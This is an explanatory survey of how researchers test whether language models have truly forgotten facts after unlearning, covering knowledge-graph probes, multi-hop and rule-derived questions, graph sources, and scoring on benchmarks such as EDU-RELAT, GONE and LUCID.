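# Testing incomplete forgetting in language models with questions built from knowledge graphs

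## What it means to test whether a fact is forgotten

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. The demand for it in large language models comes mainly from privacy and copyright concerns. Their training text can contain a person's private details, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand erasure. The cleanest remedy is to delete the material and retrain the model from scratch. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, call this exact unlearning and consider it impractical for models of this size, so researchers work on faster, approximate methods.

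An approximate method starts with a forget set of facts to remove and a retain set of facts to keep. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn these into two criteria in *The Unlearning Mirage*. After removal, the model should behave like one that never saw the forget set, and it should answer everything else as it did before. These criteria conflict in practice because a method strong enough to erase one fact tends to damage others.

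Four techniques recur in the experiments. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make a text more probable; gradient ascent adjusts them to make the text in the forget set less probable. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed doing this by changing the sign of the training objective. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents as a simple fix to gradient ascent, treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid, and makes smaller adjustments as that answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. The fourth technique, additional training on retained data,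 is used with the others to limit the damage. When Choi and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, accuracy on single retained facts fell from 98.9% to 12.4%. When they also trained on retained data, it stayed at 92.5%.

### A family as a graph

Evaluators often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, a network with entities as nodes and relations as labeled links. The graph shows which facts are connected, which a list of sentences hides. In *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, Dahal and Xiong criticize earlier benchmarks for treating facts as flat sentences and so overlooking these connections.

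A small example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. It has three invented people and three triples:

- (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), which reads "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross"
- (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)

The last triple is the target fact, which the unlearning method must remove. The example comes from EDU-RELAT, a benchmark of invented families that also gives people jobs and birthplaces. We will likewise assume that Camila is a nurse born in Oregon, Xavier is a banker born in Ohio, and Wyatt is a teacher born in Oregon.

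A probe is a question that tests whether the model still holds a fact. Even this tiny graph yields five kinds of probe.

| Probe | Question | Answer | What a correct answer suggests after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Camila Flores's child? | Wyatt Ross | The target fact is still there |
| Reverse | Who is Wyatt Ross's mother? | Camila Flores | The fact survives when approached from its object |
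| Multi-hop | What is the job of Camila Flores's child? | Teacher | The model may still pass through the target fact |
| Rule-derived | Who is Wyatt Ross's father? | Xavier Ross | One of the facts that imply the target remains |
| Neighbor | What is Camila Flores's job? | Nurse | The method spared a fact that it should spare |

"Whose child is Wyatt Ross?" would be a poor reverse probe because Xavier is also a correct answer. In the multi-hop probe, each triple is one hop, and Wyatt is the bridge entity, which means the question depends on him without naming him.

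The rule-derived and neighbor probes can conflict. Who Wyatt's father is counts as a fact about one of the target's own entities, so an evaluator testing for collateral damage could reasonably treat its loss as a fault, while one testing for complete forgetting could treat its survival as a leak. The graph doesn't settle which reading is right, so the evaluator has to decide what the removal was for.

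To test whether a model has forgotten the triple (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize), Dahal and Xiong would ask which prize Einstein won, then rephrase the question, then ask "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" They would also check that the model still knows Einstein was a physicist. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) later built a benchmark, described in *GONE*, with eight planned questions for each target fact: one direct, two paraphrased, one reverse, two with two hops, one with three hops, and one about a different fact that should survive. Only the direct questions are used in unlearning, so the model isn't trained to refuse the other forms. A correct answer to a paraphrased, reverse or multi-hop question therefore suggests residual knowledge, which is any knowledge of the target fact that remains in the model.

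### Why the direct question came to seem too weak

Most early unlearning benchmarks relied on direct questions. Doubts about this approach came from the related field of knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a trained model instead of removing it. In 2023, two research groups asked whether such an edit also updates the facts that depend on it.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should then change too. They edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer. The edited model reproduced 88.3% of the new facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 7.4% of chained questions like this one. The unedited model correctly answered 40.5% of the original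 versions.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers a wider range of consequences. Some of its questions concern facts that should change along with the edit, and others concern facts that should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, but the editing methods still averaged between 38% and 66% on the follow-up questions.

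These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from their results. But if an edit can pass its direct test and leave related knowledge unchanged, an erasure might too. Choi and colleagues adapted MQuAKE to test forgetting by discarding the edits and using its original facts as the ones to forget.

Shah and colleagues also argue that people rarely phrase requests the way a benchmark does. For example, someone may ask who wrote the book whose main character is Katniss Everdeen without naming "The Hunger Games". A person who has asked for private information to be removed cares whether anyone can get it, whatever wording they use.

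### Three places for the target fact

A multi-step test can place the target fact in different positions, and what a correct answer proves depends on the position. Cohen and colleagues had earlier made much the same distinctions for model edits.

The target can be a link inside a chain of facts. Answering "What is the job of Camila Flores's child?" requires the target to identify Wyatt, and then a second fact to give his job. A longer question, "What is the job of the child of Xavier Ross's wife?", puts the target in the middle. Choi and colleagues test this kind of chain with (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk) and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). Once the model forgets who runs Tesla, it should no longer be able to answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", but it should still know that Musk was born in Pretoria. Choi and colleagues concede that how far forgetting should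 spread along such chains is open to debate, since facts connect to one another almost without limit. RippleEdits has a matching category, Compositionality I, in which an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling and the test question is about his siblings' professions.

In other tests, the forgotten item is the answer to a question that describes it indirectly. Shah and colleagues set out to remove Stephen King from a model, then asked for "the author of the book whose protagonist was named Jack Torrance". The description leads to *The Shining*, and the model should have lost the last step, from book to author. A correct answer is therefore a more direct leak than it would be if the forgotten fact were only an earlier step. The counterpart in RippleEdits is Compositionality II, where "the founder of Paisley Park Records" stands in for Prince. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing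 in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sorts two-hop MQuAKE questions by the position of the edited fact, which supplies the first hop in 240 questions and the second in 359.

In the family graph, an indirect question might be "Who is the child of the woman married to Xavier Ross?" The intended route goes from Xavier to Camila, then from Camila to Wyatt through the target fact. But a model that remembers Wyatt's father can get to Wyatt without using the target fact. Dense graphs contain many such alternative routes, and you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model took.

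The target can also be a conclusion that retained facts imply. Wu and colleagues write the relevant rule as

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

With Camila, Wyatt and Xavier in place of X, Y and Z, the target follows from the two remaining family facts. The rule has exceptions in real families, since Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when the target fact is gone but still follows from what the model retains, and deep when it no longer follows. In this small graph, losing either the husband fact or the father fact would prevent the deduction.

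RippleEdits has a related category, Logical Generalization, which *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies as the most challenging. However, an editing test checks what follows from the changed fact, while deep unlearning looks for facts from which the removed fact can be deduced.

This last position reflects a disagreement about what counts as forgetting. A model retrained from scratch on everything except the statement that Camila's child is Wyatt is the ideal under the removal criterion of Shah and colleagues, because it never saw the forget set. The same model fails the standard of Wu and colleagues, because it still learned the facts about the husband and the father from which the statement can be deduced. Both standards are reasonable. The retrained model is a natural benchmark for a duty to stop using a particular record, while deducibility matters more if the purpose is to keep Camila's family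 private.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same lack of agreement across the literature and attributes inconsistent evaluation to it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, distinguish several competing goals. Faithful unlearning removes the target fact and its closely connected variants while preserving irrelevant knowledge. Deep unlearning prevents deduction of the target from supporting facts, which are retained facts that could let someone deduce or guess it. Their own goal, leak-resistant unlearning, requires the fact to remain inaccessible through many different reasoning paths and under deliberate attempts to recover it.

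### Who does the reasoning

Benchmarks differ in whether the model has to combine the facts itself. It does in the tests of Choi and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, where it receives the whole question at once and has to find the bridge entity without help.

Wu and colleagues leave the inference to the evaluator. The model answers a series of simple questions, such as "Who is Xavier Ross to Wyatt Ross?", and an algorithm applies logical rules to the facts that remain in the model. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, also collect facts one at a time, but they pass them to a second language model, called an LLM judge. They instruct the judge to use only those facts and to rate from 0 to 5 how surely the target fact follows from them.

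The two approaches can give opposite results for the same model, because a model that knows two facts can't always combine them. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and the unedited model still answered just 40.5% of the chained questions. A model with this weakness might know Camila's husband and Wyatt's father but fail to name the child of Xavier's wife. A test that leaves the reasoning to the model would count this as successful forgetting, while an evaluator with the same two facts would deduce that the child is Wyatt. Newer models are better at chaining, so this gap has probably narrowed. The three that Qian and colleagues tested scored above 80% on their benchmarks before unlearning, though on different questions.

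Conversely, a model can give the right final answer without holding the facts that should lead to it. Choi and colleagues show an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any unlearning, places Castres Olympique, a French sports team, in the United Kingdom but still correctly names Europe as its continent. A model that had completely forgotten Wyatt could likewise guess from Camila's birthplace that her child was born in Oregon. Simple questions can also mislead an evaluator, because, as Wu and colleagues warn, it is hard to find the right prompt for checking whether a model holds a fact, and a bad prompt makes a known fact look absent.

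These errors are harder to spot after unlearning than after editing. An edit gives the evaluator a new correct answer to look for, whereas successful unlearning should produce a wrong answer or a refusal. A model may also respond in these ways because it cannot chain facts together or because the unlearning method has damaged it. Shah and colleagues partly address this problem by using only probes that the model could answer before unlearning. Neighbor probes help detect a damaged model, since it will fail those as well.

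The right approach depends on the threat. Letting the model reason shows what a person could learn from one indirect question, while letting the evaluator reason shows what a patient adversary could piece together from many direct ones.

Wei and colleagues describe a case that a direct test would miss and only an adversary who also asked about related facts would catch. The target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. For each fact, they offered the model the choices Yes, No and Unknown and measured its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one choice. A fact counted as held if the model chose Yes with an entropy of at most 1. Unlearning raised the target's entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, so by the direct test the model had forgotten it. Entropy stayed under the limit for two other facts, that B+H Architects is known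 for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441). The judge inferred the target from these two facts. This inference is more a good guess than a deduction, since a firm known for its link with an owner need not have designed every building the owner has. Because the judge did all the reasoning, the result does not show whether the unlearned model could have made the same guess unaided.

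## Where the graph comes from

Wei and colleagues could ask about the facts surrounding B+H Architects because they had a graph of those facts. If a triple is missing from the graph, evaluators won't look for leaks that depend on it. This isn't a problem for invented families such as those in EDU-RELAT, because the designers write every fact. For real or published knowledge, evaluators take triples from a public database, the text to be forgotten, or the model's own answers before unlearning.

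| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | A choice of relations and entities | Triples that editors have recorded, mostly about well-known subjects | Facts that nobody has entered |
| Text | The documents to forget, sometimes with the documents to keep | Triples found in those documents | Related facts that the model learned elsewhere |
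| The model | The name of an entity | Triples taken from the model's answers | Facts that the model holds but does not mention |

### Sampling a public database

Wikidata is a general, volunteer-edited database of facts. YAGO3-10, which Wei and colleagues used, combines material from Wikipedia, Wikidata and the lexical database WordNet. It holds more than a million triples about 123,182 entities, but only 37 types of relation. ConceptNet records everyday associations, such as what an object is used for.

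For the GONE benchmark, Dahal and colleagues took their target facts from seven Wikidata relations, including a country's capital, a film's director and a person's citizenship. They required at least 12 sitelinks, which are links from a Wikidata entry to pages about its subject on Wikipedia and its sister sites. A subject with that many pages has probably appeared often in a model's training text. They then built longer chains from 16 fixed patterns, eight with two hops and eight with three. One three-hop pattern goes from a film to its director, then to the director's country of citizenship and then to that country's capital.

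A database also helps in choosing which facts the model should retain. If the target is a prize that someone won, Dahal and colleagues might keep the person's birthplace, but no relation involving awards. They also search the graph to make sure that no path of up to three steps connects the retained object to the forgotten one.

That search cannot follow a link that is missing from Wikidata, so two facts may look unconnected there and still be connected in the model. Gaps also affect the scoring. Dahal and colleagues describe their Wikidata relations as largely functional, meaning that each subject has one correct object, but films often have several producers and some people hold two citizenships. If Wikidata lists only one of them, a model that correctly names another is marked wrong, and after unlearning this scoring error looks like forgetting.

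ConceptNet has this problem throughout, because most objects have many uses and many possible locations. Dahal and colleagues therefore left it out of their multi-hop and reverse tests and used it only for a simpler experiment with single facts.

### Extracting triples from a text

When a publisher wants a model to forget a book, the obvious source for the graph is the book itself. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues built a pipeline for this called HANKER in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (2025), and renamed it LUCID in the published version, *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026). They applied it to MUSE, an older benchmark with two collections. In the first, a model should forget some news articles and keep others. In the second, it should forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what a fan encyclopedia says about them.

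The pipeline first splits the forget text and the retain text into passages and identifies which names and pronouns refer to the same entity. REBEL-large, a model trained to find entities and relations, then converts the passages into triples. This produces one graph of the facts to forget and another of the facts to keep.

Next, the pipeline deletes every forget-graph triple that also appears in the retain graph. If the fan encyclopedia gives the name of Harry's school, the model is supposed to retain that fact, so a correct answer is not evidence that unlearning failed. This step removed about a third of the triples, shrinking the news graph from 24,763 to 16,912 and the books graph from 41,123 to 27,254.

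Finally, the language model DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining triple with its source passage and writes up to five questions with answers. This produced 69,609 test cases for the news and 111,855 for the books, about four per fact.

MUSE's own test is far smaller. Jiang and colleagues counted a triple as covered if both of its entities appeared in a MUSE question, which can overstate coverage because a question can mention both entities but be about something else. Even so, the questions covered only 0.78% of the news triples and 7.11% of the books triples. Of the 2,922 books triples covered, 2,449 also appeared in the retain text, so the model was allowed to keep those facts.

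Jiang and colleagues measured how much such duplicates distort the results by testing four unlearned news models with and without them. ROUGE recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces, and the entailment score uses another model to check whether the answer agrees in meaning with the reference. Duplicates inflated ROUGE by between 19.7% and 26.1%, depending on the unlearning method, and the entailment score by between 32.4% and 35.2%. For the task-vector method, for example, the entailment score was 0.46 with duplicates and 0.34 without. A higher score means that the model retains more, so the duplicates made unlearning look less successful than it was.

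The raw number of remembered answers fell more steeply, by 71.3% to 73.3%, when Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates and counted only answers that contained every word of the reference. But the test also had 45% fewer questions, so the share of questions answered this way is a fairer measure of the effect. For the task-vector model, that share fell from 14.4% to 7.0%.

The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' comparison with MUSE. Before any unlearning, LUCID detected 4,688 remembered answers in the news model and MUSE detected 33, which they describe as a 142-fold increase in detection power. But LUCID used about 700 times as many questions, and its hit rate was 6.7%, against 33% for MUSE's 100 questions. LUCID adds breadth by covering thousands of facts that the older questions don't.

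Extraction also introduces errors. Jiang and colleagues manually checked the triples extracted from 100 passages in each collection and found that 76% of those from the news were accurate, but only 61% of those from the novels. Fiction often leaves relationships implicit or spreads them over many pages.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, took more care with the same seven novels. They first used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to compile a catalog of entities, so that Lily Evans and Lily Potter became one node. They then extracted relations chapter by chapter, had a second model look for omissions, and merged overlapping descriptions such as "sibling of" and "sister of". They also added relations that the extracted facts implied, including missing inverses.

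Their graph has 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples. The LUCID graph of the novels has 21,523 entities and 41,123 triples before deduplication. The two teams wanted different levels of detail, so neither size is the correct one, but a tenfold difference between graphs of the same books means that the extraction method largely determines what an evaluator can test. The method matters most for multi-hop questions, because if Lily Evans and Lily Potter remain separate nodes, any chain that passes through her can break.

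### Asking the model itself

Shah and colleagues build their graph from the model that will undergo unlearning. They start with only a seed entity, such as Stephen King, and need no database or source text. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Ask about the entity.** A prompt generates questions on ten aspects of the subject, including its basic description, related entities, lesser-known facts and controversies. The model's answers are the raw material.
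2. **Split the answers into triples.** A language model turns the text into single facts such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). Where it makes sense, it writes each fact in both directions.
3. **Expand the graph.** The new entities become subjects of further questions. The search is breadth-first, which means that it deals with all of King's direct neighbors before moving on to their neighbors. A decay factor keeps the graph from growing out of control.
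4. **Merge aliases.** The model is asked whether, for example, Stephen King and Stephen Edwin King are the same. If it confirms this with high confidence, the two nodes become one.
5. **Filter for relevance.** The model rates each triple from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the seed entity. This removes generic nodes such as "books", along with facts that forgetting King should not affect.

The decay factor α sets the size of each new layer relative to the previous one. If the first layer has b₀ nodes, the next has b₀α, and the one after that b₀α². The total up to layer d is

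N = b₀ + b₀α + … + b₀α^d = b₀(1 − α^(d+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8, Shah and colleagues report an average of 57.6 nodes at depth 1, 103.7 at depth 2 and 140.5 at depth 3. The formula reproduces all three numbers if b₀ is 57.6 and their depth 1 corresponds to d = 0. The layers then contain 57.6, 46.1 and 36.9 nodes.

Such a close match suggests that the decay rule determined the size of these graphs more than the model's knowledge did. The rule also limits the total to 57.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 288 nodes, however deep the search goes. Because each layer is smaller than the last, an entity adds on average less than one new entity to the next layer. The graph is therefore dense around Stephen King and sparse further out, where the evaluator has to find material for longer chains.

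Each node needs at least three calls to a model: one to get information, one to extract facts and one to check for aliases. At that rate, 140.5 nodes would take about 420 calls. The actual number ranged from 228 to 1,942 per entity, depending on the density of the graph, the number of alias checks and how often a call failed. Each graph only has to be built once, since it can be used to test any number of unlearning methods on the same model.

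Shah and colleagues also checked whether their graphs contained the facts tested by two older benchmarks, RWKU (13,131 questions about 200 famous people) and TOFU (4,000 questions about invented authors). GPT-4o-mini identified the main entity and relation in each question. A question counted as covered if the graph contained the matching triple and a question made from that triple had the same answer. The graphs covered 78.1% of RWKU and 65.9% of TOFU. They reached their maximum coverage at an average of 143 nodes for RWKU and 36 for TOFU.

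These figures somewhat overstate coverage because partial matches counted. A single title was enough for "What are some of the books Hina Ameen has written?", for example. Even so, the graphs did not cover more than a fifth of the RWKU questions and a third of the TOFU questions. Gaps in the models' knowledge probably explain only part of the TOFU shortfall, because models learn TOFU's invented facts through additional training just before the test.

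Wang and colleagues measured more directly what a model leaves out. They looked for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object and together support the target. They searched for these paths first by questioning the model and then in their Harry Potter graph, where they counted only paths whose facts the same model could identify in a multiple-choice test. For Gemma4-31B-Base, questioning found 828 paths, while searching the graph found 2,794. For Qwen3.5-27B, the numbers were 2,218 and 3,197.

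The search may have found some paths that the graph lacks, so these numbers don't give an exact rate of omission. But they suggest that models can recognize much more than they state when given an open request for information, and that this gap varies greatly between models. Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap by also decoding names from the model's intermediate layers, including names that never appeared in its answers, which raised the counts to 1,376 and 2,618.

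The problem is likely to be worse for obscure subjects. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that models give inconsistent answers about specialized topics such as new protein compounds, and call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their test uses questions to expose knowledge hidden in the model, but writing those questions requires first getting enough of that knowledge out of the model. When someone asks for private details to be erased, the model may well output little about that person without specific questions.

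Public databases have the same gap, and requiring at least 12 sitelinks widens it. Dahal and colleagues expect that even little-known people usually have enough recorded connections, such as an employer or a location, for graph-based unlearning to work. Their benchmark doesn't test this, because its popularity filter excludes such people.

A graph made from answers can also change from one run to the next, so two evaluators may test the same method with different questions. It also doesn't show where the model learned a fact, which matters when the forget and retain texts overlap. For the Harry Potter task in MUSE, Shah and colleagues therefore chose as seed entities the names that appeared in MUSE's forget questions but not in its retain questions, plus the ten entities that the book mentions most often. LUCID handles the overlap better because it has both texts, but it only recognizes exact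 matches, so it treats (Lily Potter, child, Harry Potter) from one text and (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter) from the other as different facts.

### Keeping only what the model knew

A model may never have learned a given fact from a database or book. Many evaluators therefore apply a known-fact filter, which drops every probe that the model could not answer before unlearning.

LUCID shows why this is useful. Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter, and their original news model reproduced the full reference answer for only 4,688 of 69,609 questions. By the more lenient entailment test, it answered 23,605 correctly, still only about a third. For the remaining questions, a wrong answer after unlearning is not evidence of forgetting.

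Shah and colleagues and Dahal and colleagues both use this filter. Wang and colleagues also require the model to be confident. They turn each triple into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "Unknown" option, and keep the triple only if the model picks the right answer with low entropy. The threshold still allows some uncertainty. With five options, an entropy of 1 bit could mean that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 82.9% and spreads the rest evenly, or that it gives the correct answer and one wrong answer 50% each.

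These filters let through some questions that the original model gets wrong. Before unlearning, the model in Shah and colleagues' main experiment scored 98.6% on one-hop probes, 97.2% on two-hop probes and 84.1% on three-hop probes. With a strict filter, it would have scored 100% on all three.

The discrepancy is larger in GONE. Dahal and colleagues score forgetting as one minus ROUGE recall, so a model that still knows everything should score close to 0. Before any unlearning, Mistral-7B scored 0.582 on multi-hop questions. Some of its answers may have been correct but worded differently from the reference answers, and the prompt used for filtering may have differed from the one used for testing. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the final score would credit the unlearning method with forgetting that it did not produce.

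Luck has a similar effect. Suppose that a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has an even chance on the other half. One round of filtering keeps the first group and half of the second. If the unchanged model then answers the remaining questions again, it should get about 83% right. This can happen when answers are sampled randomly or when the wording changes between the filter and the test. The remedy is to run the actual test on the original model too and compare the results.

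The filter also skews the test toward facts that the model recalls well and chains that it follows easily. GONE was meant to have equal numbers of direct and three-hop questions, but the finished question-and-answer set has 180 direct questions and only 63 with three hops. Some targets may have lacked a suitable chain, and some questions may have been ambiguous, but the filter would also have removed chains that were too hard. Results for long chains therefore cover only those that a model could already follow.

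Comparisons between models become harder too, because each model may keep a different set of questions. Wei and colleagues, for example, selected 200 target facts separately for each model. Wang and colleagues also selected facts separately for each model, then chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. This makes the test demanding, because someone could recover these facts by more routes than others, but it doesn't show how well a method would work on a typical fact.

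### When another model writes the questions

Even a correct triple can lead to a bad question, and fluent wording makes the error easy to overlook. In the manual check of LUCID, 99% of the questions were clear, but only 91% of the news questions and 84% of the books questions were relevant to the fact and its context. The share of answers that matched the source was also 91% for news and 84% for books.

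The prompt that Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 includes a sample question that does not test the intended fact. The sample triple links Lent to the Greek Orthodox religion, but the question asks how long Lent lasts, with "40 days" as the answer. The passage states this fact, but the triple does not. A question like this may even test something the model should keep, because the search for duplicates compared only the triple.

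Multi-hop questions leave more room for error, and Qian and colleagues check theirs more thoroughly. They use the Wikidata triples from MQuAKE for one dataset and extract triples from the Harry Potter novels for the other. GPT-4o then writes a question that must not name the bridge entity. For example, it might ask on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A separate model breaks the question into parts, which must match the original facts that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe. Another check rejects questions with several possible answers, such as one that asks for any country associated with a person.

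Qian and colleagues acknowledge that noise and shortcuts may remain. A model could guess Europe from the French name in their example, even if it had forgotten the man's citizenship.

A known-fact filter catches some of these mistakes. If the reference answer is wrong, the original model will usually fail the question, and the filter will remove it. But a question that gives away its answer easily passes the filter, and the unlearned model can still answer it, so the evaluator records a leak where there may be none.

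## Questions derived from logical rules

Wu and colleagues avoid most of these wording problems by asking only short, fixed questions about single facts and having a program do the deduction. This lets them define complete forgetting exactly, at least for facts that rules can connect.

### What the retained facts imply

The rule from the family example,

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y),

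has two conditions and one conclusion. That conclusion may in turn meet a condition of another rule, so the program continues until no rule produces anything new. The result is the deductive closure, the smallest set that contains the original facts and everything the rules can derive from them. For a set of facts K and a set of rules R, Wu and colleagues write it as Ω(K, R).

Let K be the facts that a model held before unlearning, and U the facts that it lost. A target fact k counts as deeply unlearned if

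k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

which means that k is not in the closure of the facts that remain. The definition also covers ordinary forgetting, because a target that the model still holds is automatically in the closure.

A method that erased everything would meet this definition, so the evaluator also needs to know how little erasing would have been enough. A minimal removal set is a set of facts whose loss makes the target impossible to deduce, but where restoring any one of them would make it deducible again. With only the rule above, Camila's family has two such sets, one consisting of the target and the husband fact, and the other of the target and the father fact.

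Minimal sets can also differ in size. Suppose the model knows two more facts, that Wyatt's mother is Camila and that Xavier's wife is Camila, and that the program has two more rules:

- (Y, mother, X) → (X, child, Y)
- (Y, father, Z) and (Z, wife, X) → (Y, mother, X)

The target now follows from the mother fact alone, and the mother fact follows from the father and wife facts. One minimal set contains the target, mother and father facts. If the father fact stays, the model has to forget the target, mother, husband and wife facts. Both sets are minimal because the model could recover the target if it kept any one of their facts.

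### Scoring a removal

Two numbers describe how close a method came. Recall is the share of a minimal removal set that the model lost. Where there are several minimal sets, Wu and colleagues use the one that gives the highest share:

Recall = max over all minimal sets M of |U ∩ M| / |M|.

The vertical bars count the facts in a set, and U ∩ M contains the facts that are in both U and M. If M* is the set that gave the highest share, accuracy is the proportion of all other facts that the model still holds:

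Accuracy = |(K \ M*) \ U| / |K \ M*|.

The single husband-and-father rule and the original nine facts, three about family ties and six about jobs and birthplaces, show how these scores work. If the model loses only the target, it has lost one of the two facts in either minimal set, so recall is 1/2. It still holds all seven facts outside that set, so accuracy is 7/7, or 1.

| Facts lost | Recall | Accuracy | Is the target still held or deducible? |
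|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Target and husband | 1 | 1 | No |
| Target, husband and father | 1 | 6/7 | No |
| Target and Camila's job | 1/2 | 6/7 | Yes |
| Husband only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| All nine | 1 | 0 | No |

Losing both the father fact and the husband fact lowers accuracy, because losing one of them was enough. This offers an answer to the earlier question about Wyatt's father. The fact is a leak if the model also knows who Camila's husband is, and otherwise the model can keep it.

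A model that has forgotten only the husband fact gets the same scores as one that has forgotten only the target, even though the first model would still name Camila's child. Recall weights the target the same as any other fact in the set, so an evaluator should report separately whether the model has forgotten the target.

### Finding the removal sets

Recall is hard to compute because a target can have a huge number of minimal sets. If ten separate deductions lead to it and each has two conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to block them all. Wu and colleagues note that finding the best-matching set can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. The task resembles hitting set, a standard NP-hard problem of choosing at least one item from each of many overlapping groups.

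They therefore take a random sample of minimal sets, building each one in two stages.

1. **Block every deduction.** The program starts with the target and finds every combination of facts that implies it. Unless a combination already contains a chosen fact, the program picks one of its facts at random for removal. It then does the same for each fact it picked, since other facts may imply that one too.
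2. **Put back what isn't needed.** The program goes through the chosen facts in random order and restores any that it can restore without making the target deducible. It repeats this until it can restore nothing more.

The five family facts and three rules show why the second stage matters. The program has to remove the target and the mother fact. It might also remove the husband fact to block the first rule, and then the father fact to block the deduction of the mother fact. But removing the father fact also blocks the first rule, so the program can restore the husband fact. The removed facts are then the three-fact set of the target, the mother fact and the father fact.

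The program repeats both stages with new random choices and collects the different results. Wu and colleagues obtained between 6 and 17 different sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset. They prove that every set found is minimal, but the sample may not include every minimal set. If it lacks the set that best matches what the model lost, the reported recall will be too low.

### The families of EDU-RELAT

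The dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 invented people. It has 400 facts about family relationships and 300 biographical facts, which give each person's birth year, birthplace and job. Its 48 rules connect 11 relations: child, father, mother, husband, wife, brother, sister, aunt, uncle, nephew and niece.

Wu and colleagues first considered using a real knowledge base but found too many gaps in it. For example, it sometimes recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. They therefore generated families spanning four generations, with one to four children per couple. Children usually take their father's surname and are often born in the same US state as a parent. Birth years fit the family tree, and jobs fit the period.

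They then trained each model on the facts as questions and answers, for 10 or 15 passes through the data, so that it memorized every fact. This served the same purpose as a known-fact filter, although a model may store newly taught facts differently from those it learned in its original training.

Questions about family facts name both people and ask for the relation, unlike the direct probes described earlier. The answer to "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" is "Child", whereas a direct probe would ask for the name of Camila's child. Because there are only 11 relations, a model that has lost the fact could still guess correctly, especially as child, father and mother are the most common relations in the dataset. A correct guess makes a lost fact look retained, which lowers recall if the fact is in the removal set and raises accuracy if it isn't.

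The rules themselves deserve a closer look. Wu and colleagues print all ten rules that conclude that someone is a person's child. Eight are sensible, such as the rule that if C's mother is A and B's brother is C, then A's child is B. The other two are wrong as printed. One of them is

(A, child, C) and (B, wife, C) → (A, child, B).

If A's child is C and B's wife is C, then B is A's son-in-law, not A's child. The other rule has the same error with a daughter-in-law. The intended rule was probably that a spouse's child is also one's own. This may be only a printing error, but if the program used the rules in this form, it would have tried to block some false deductions, which could have made the removal sets larger than they should be.

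The husband-and-father rule is not one of the ten, but applying the full set may lead to the same conclusion in two steps, for example by first deducing who the mother is.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Wu and colleagues chose five target facts for each of the 11 relations, 55 in total, and removed them one at a time. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, the task-vector method and Who's Harry Potter, which is named after an experiment on forgetting the novels. Like the task-vector method, Who's Harry Potter starts by training a copy of the model until it overfits the target, but it leaves the original model's weights unchanged. During text generation, it lowers the probability of every word that the overfitted copy scores higher than the original does.

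Each method has a setting that controls its strength. For gradient ascent and NPO it is the number of training steps, which Wu and colleagues doubled from 1 to 16, or to 32 for one model. At each setting they measured recall and accuracy. They then reported the average recall that a method reached while keeping accuracy at 0.8 or higher, and the average accuracy that it kept while reaching a recall of at least 0.8. The second measure gave these results:

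| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

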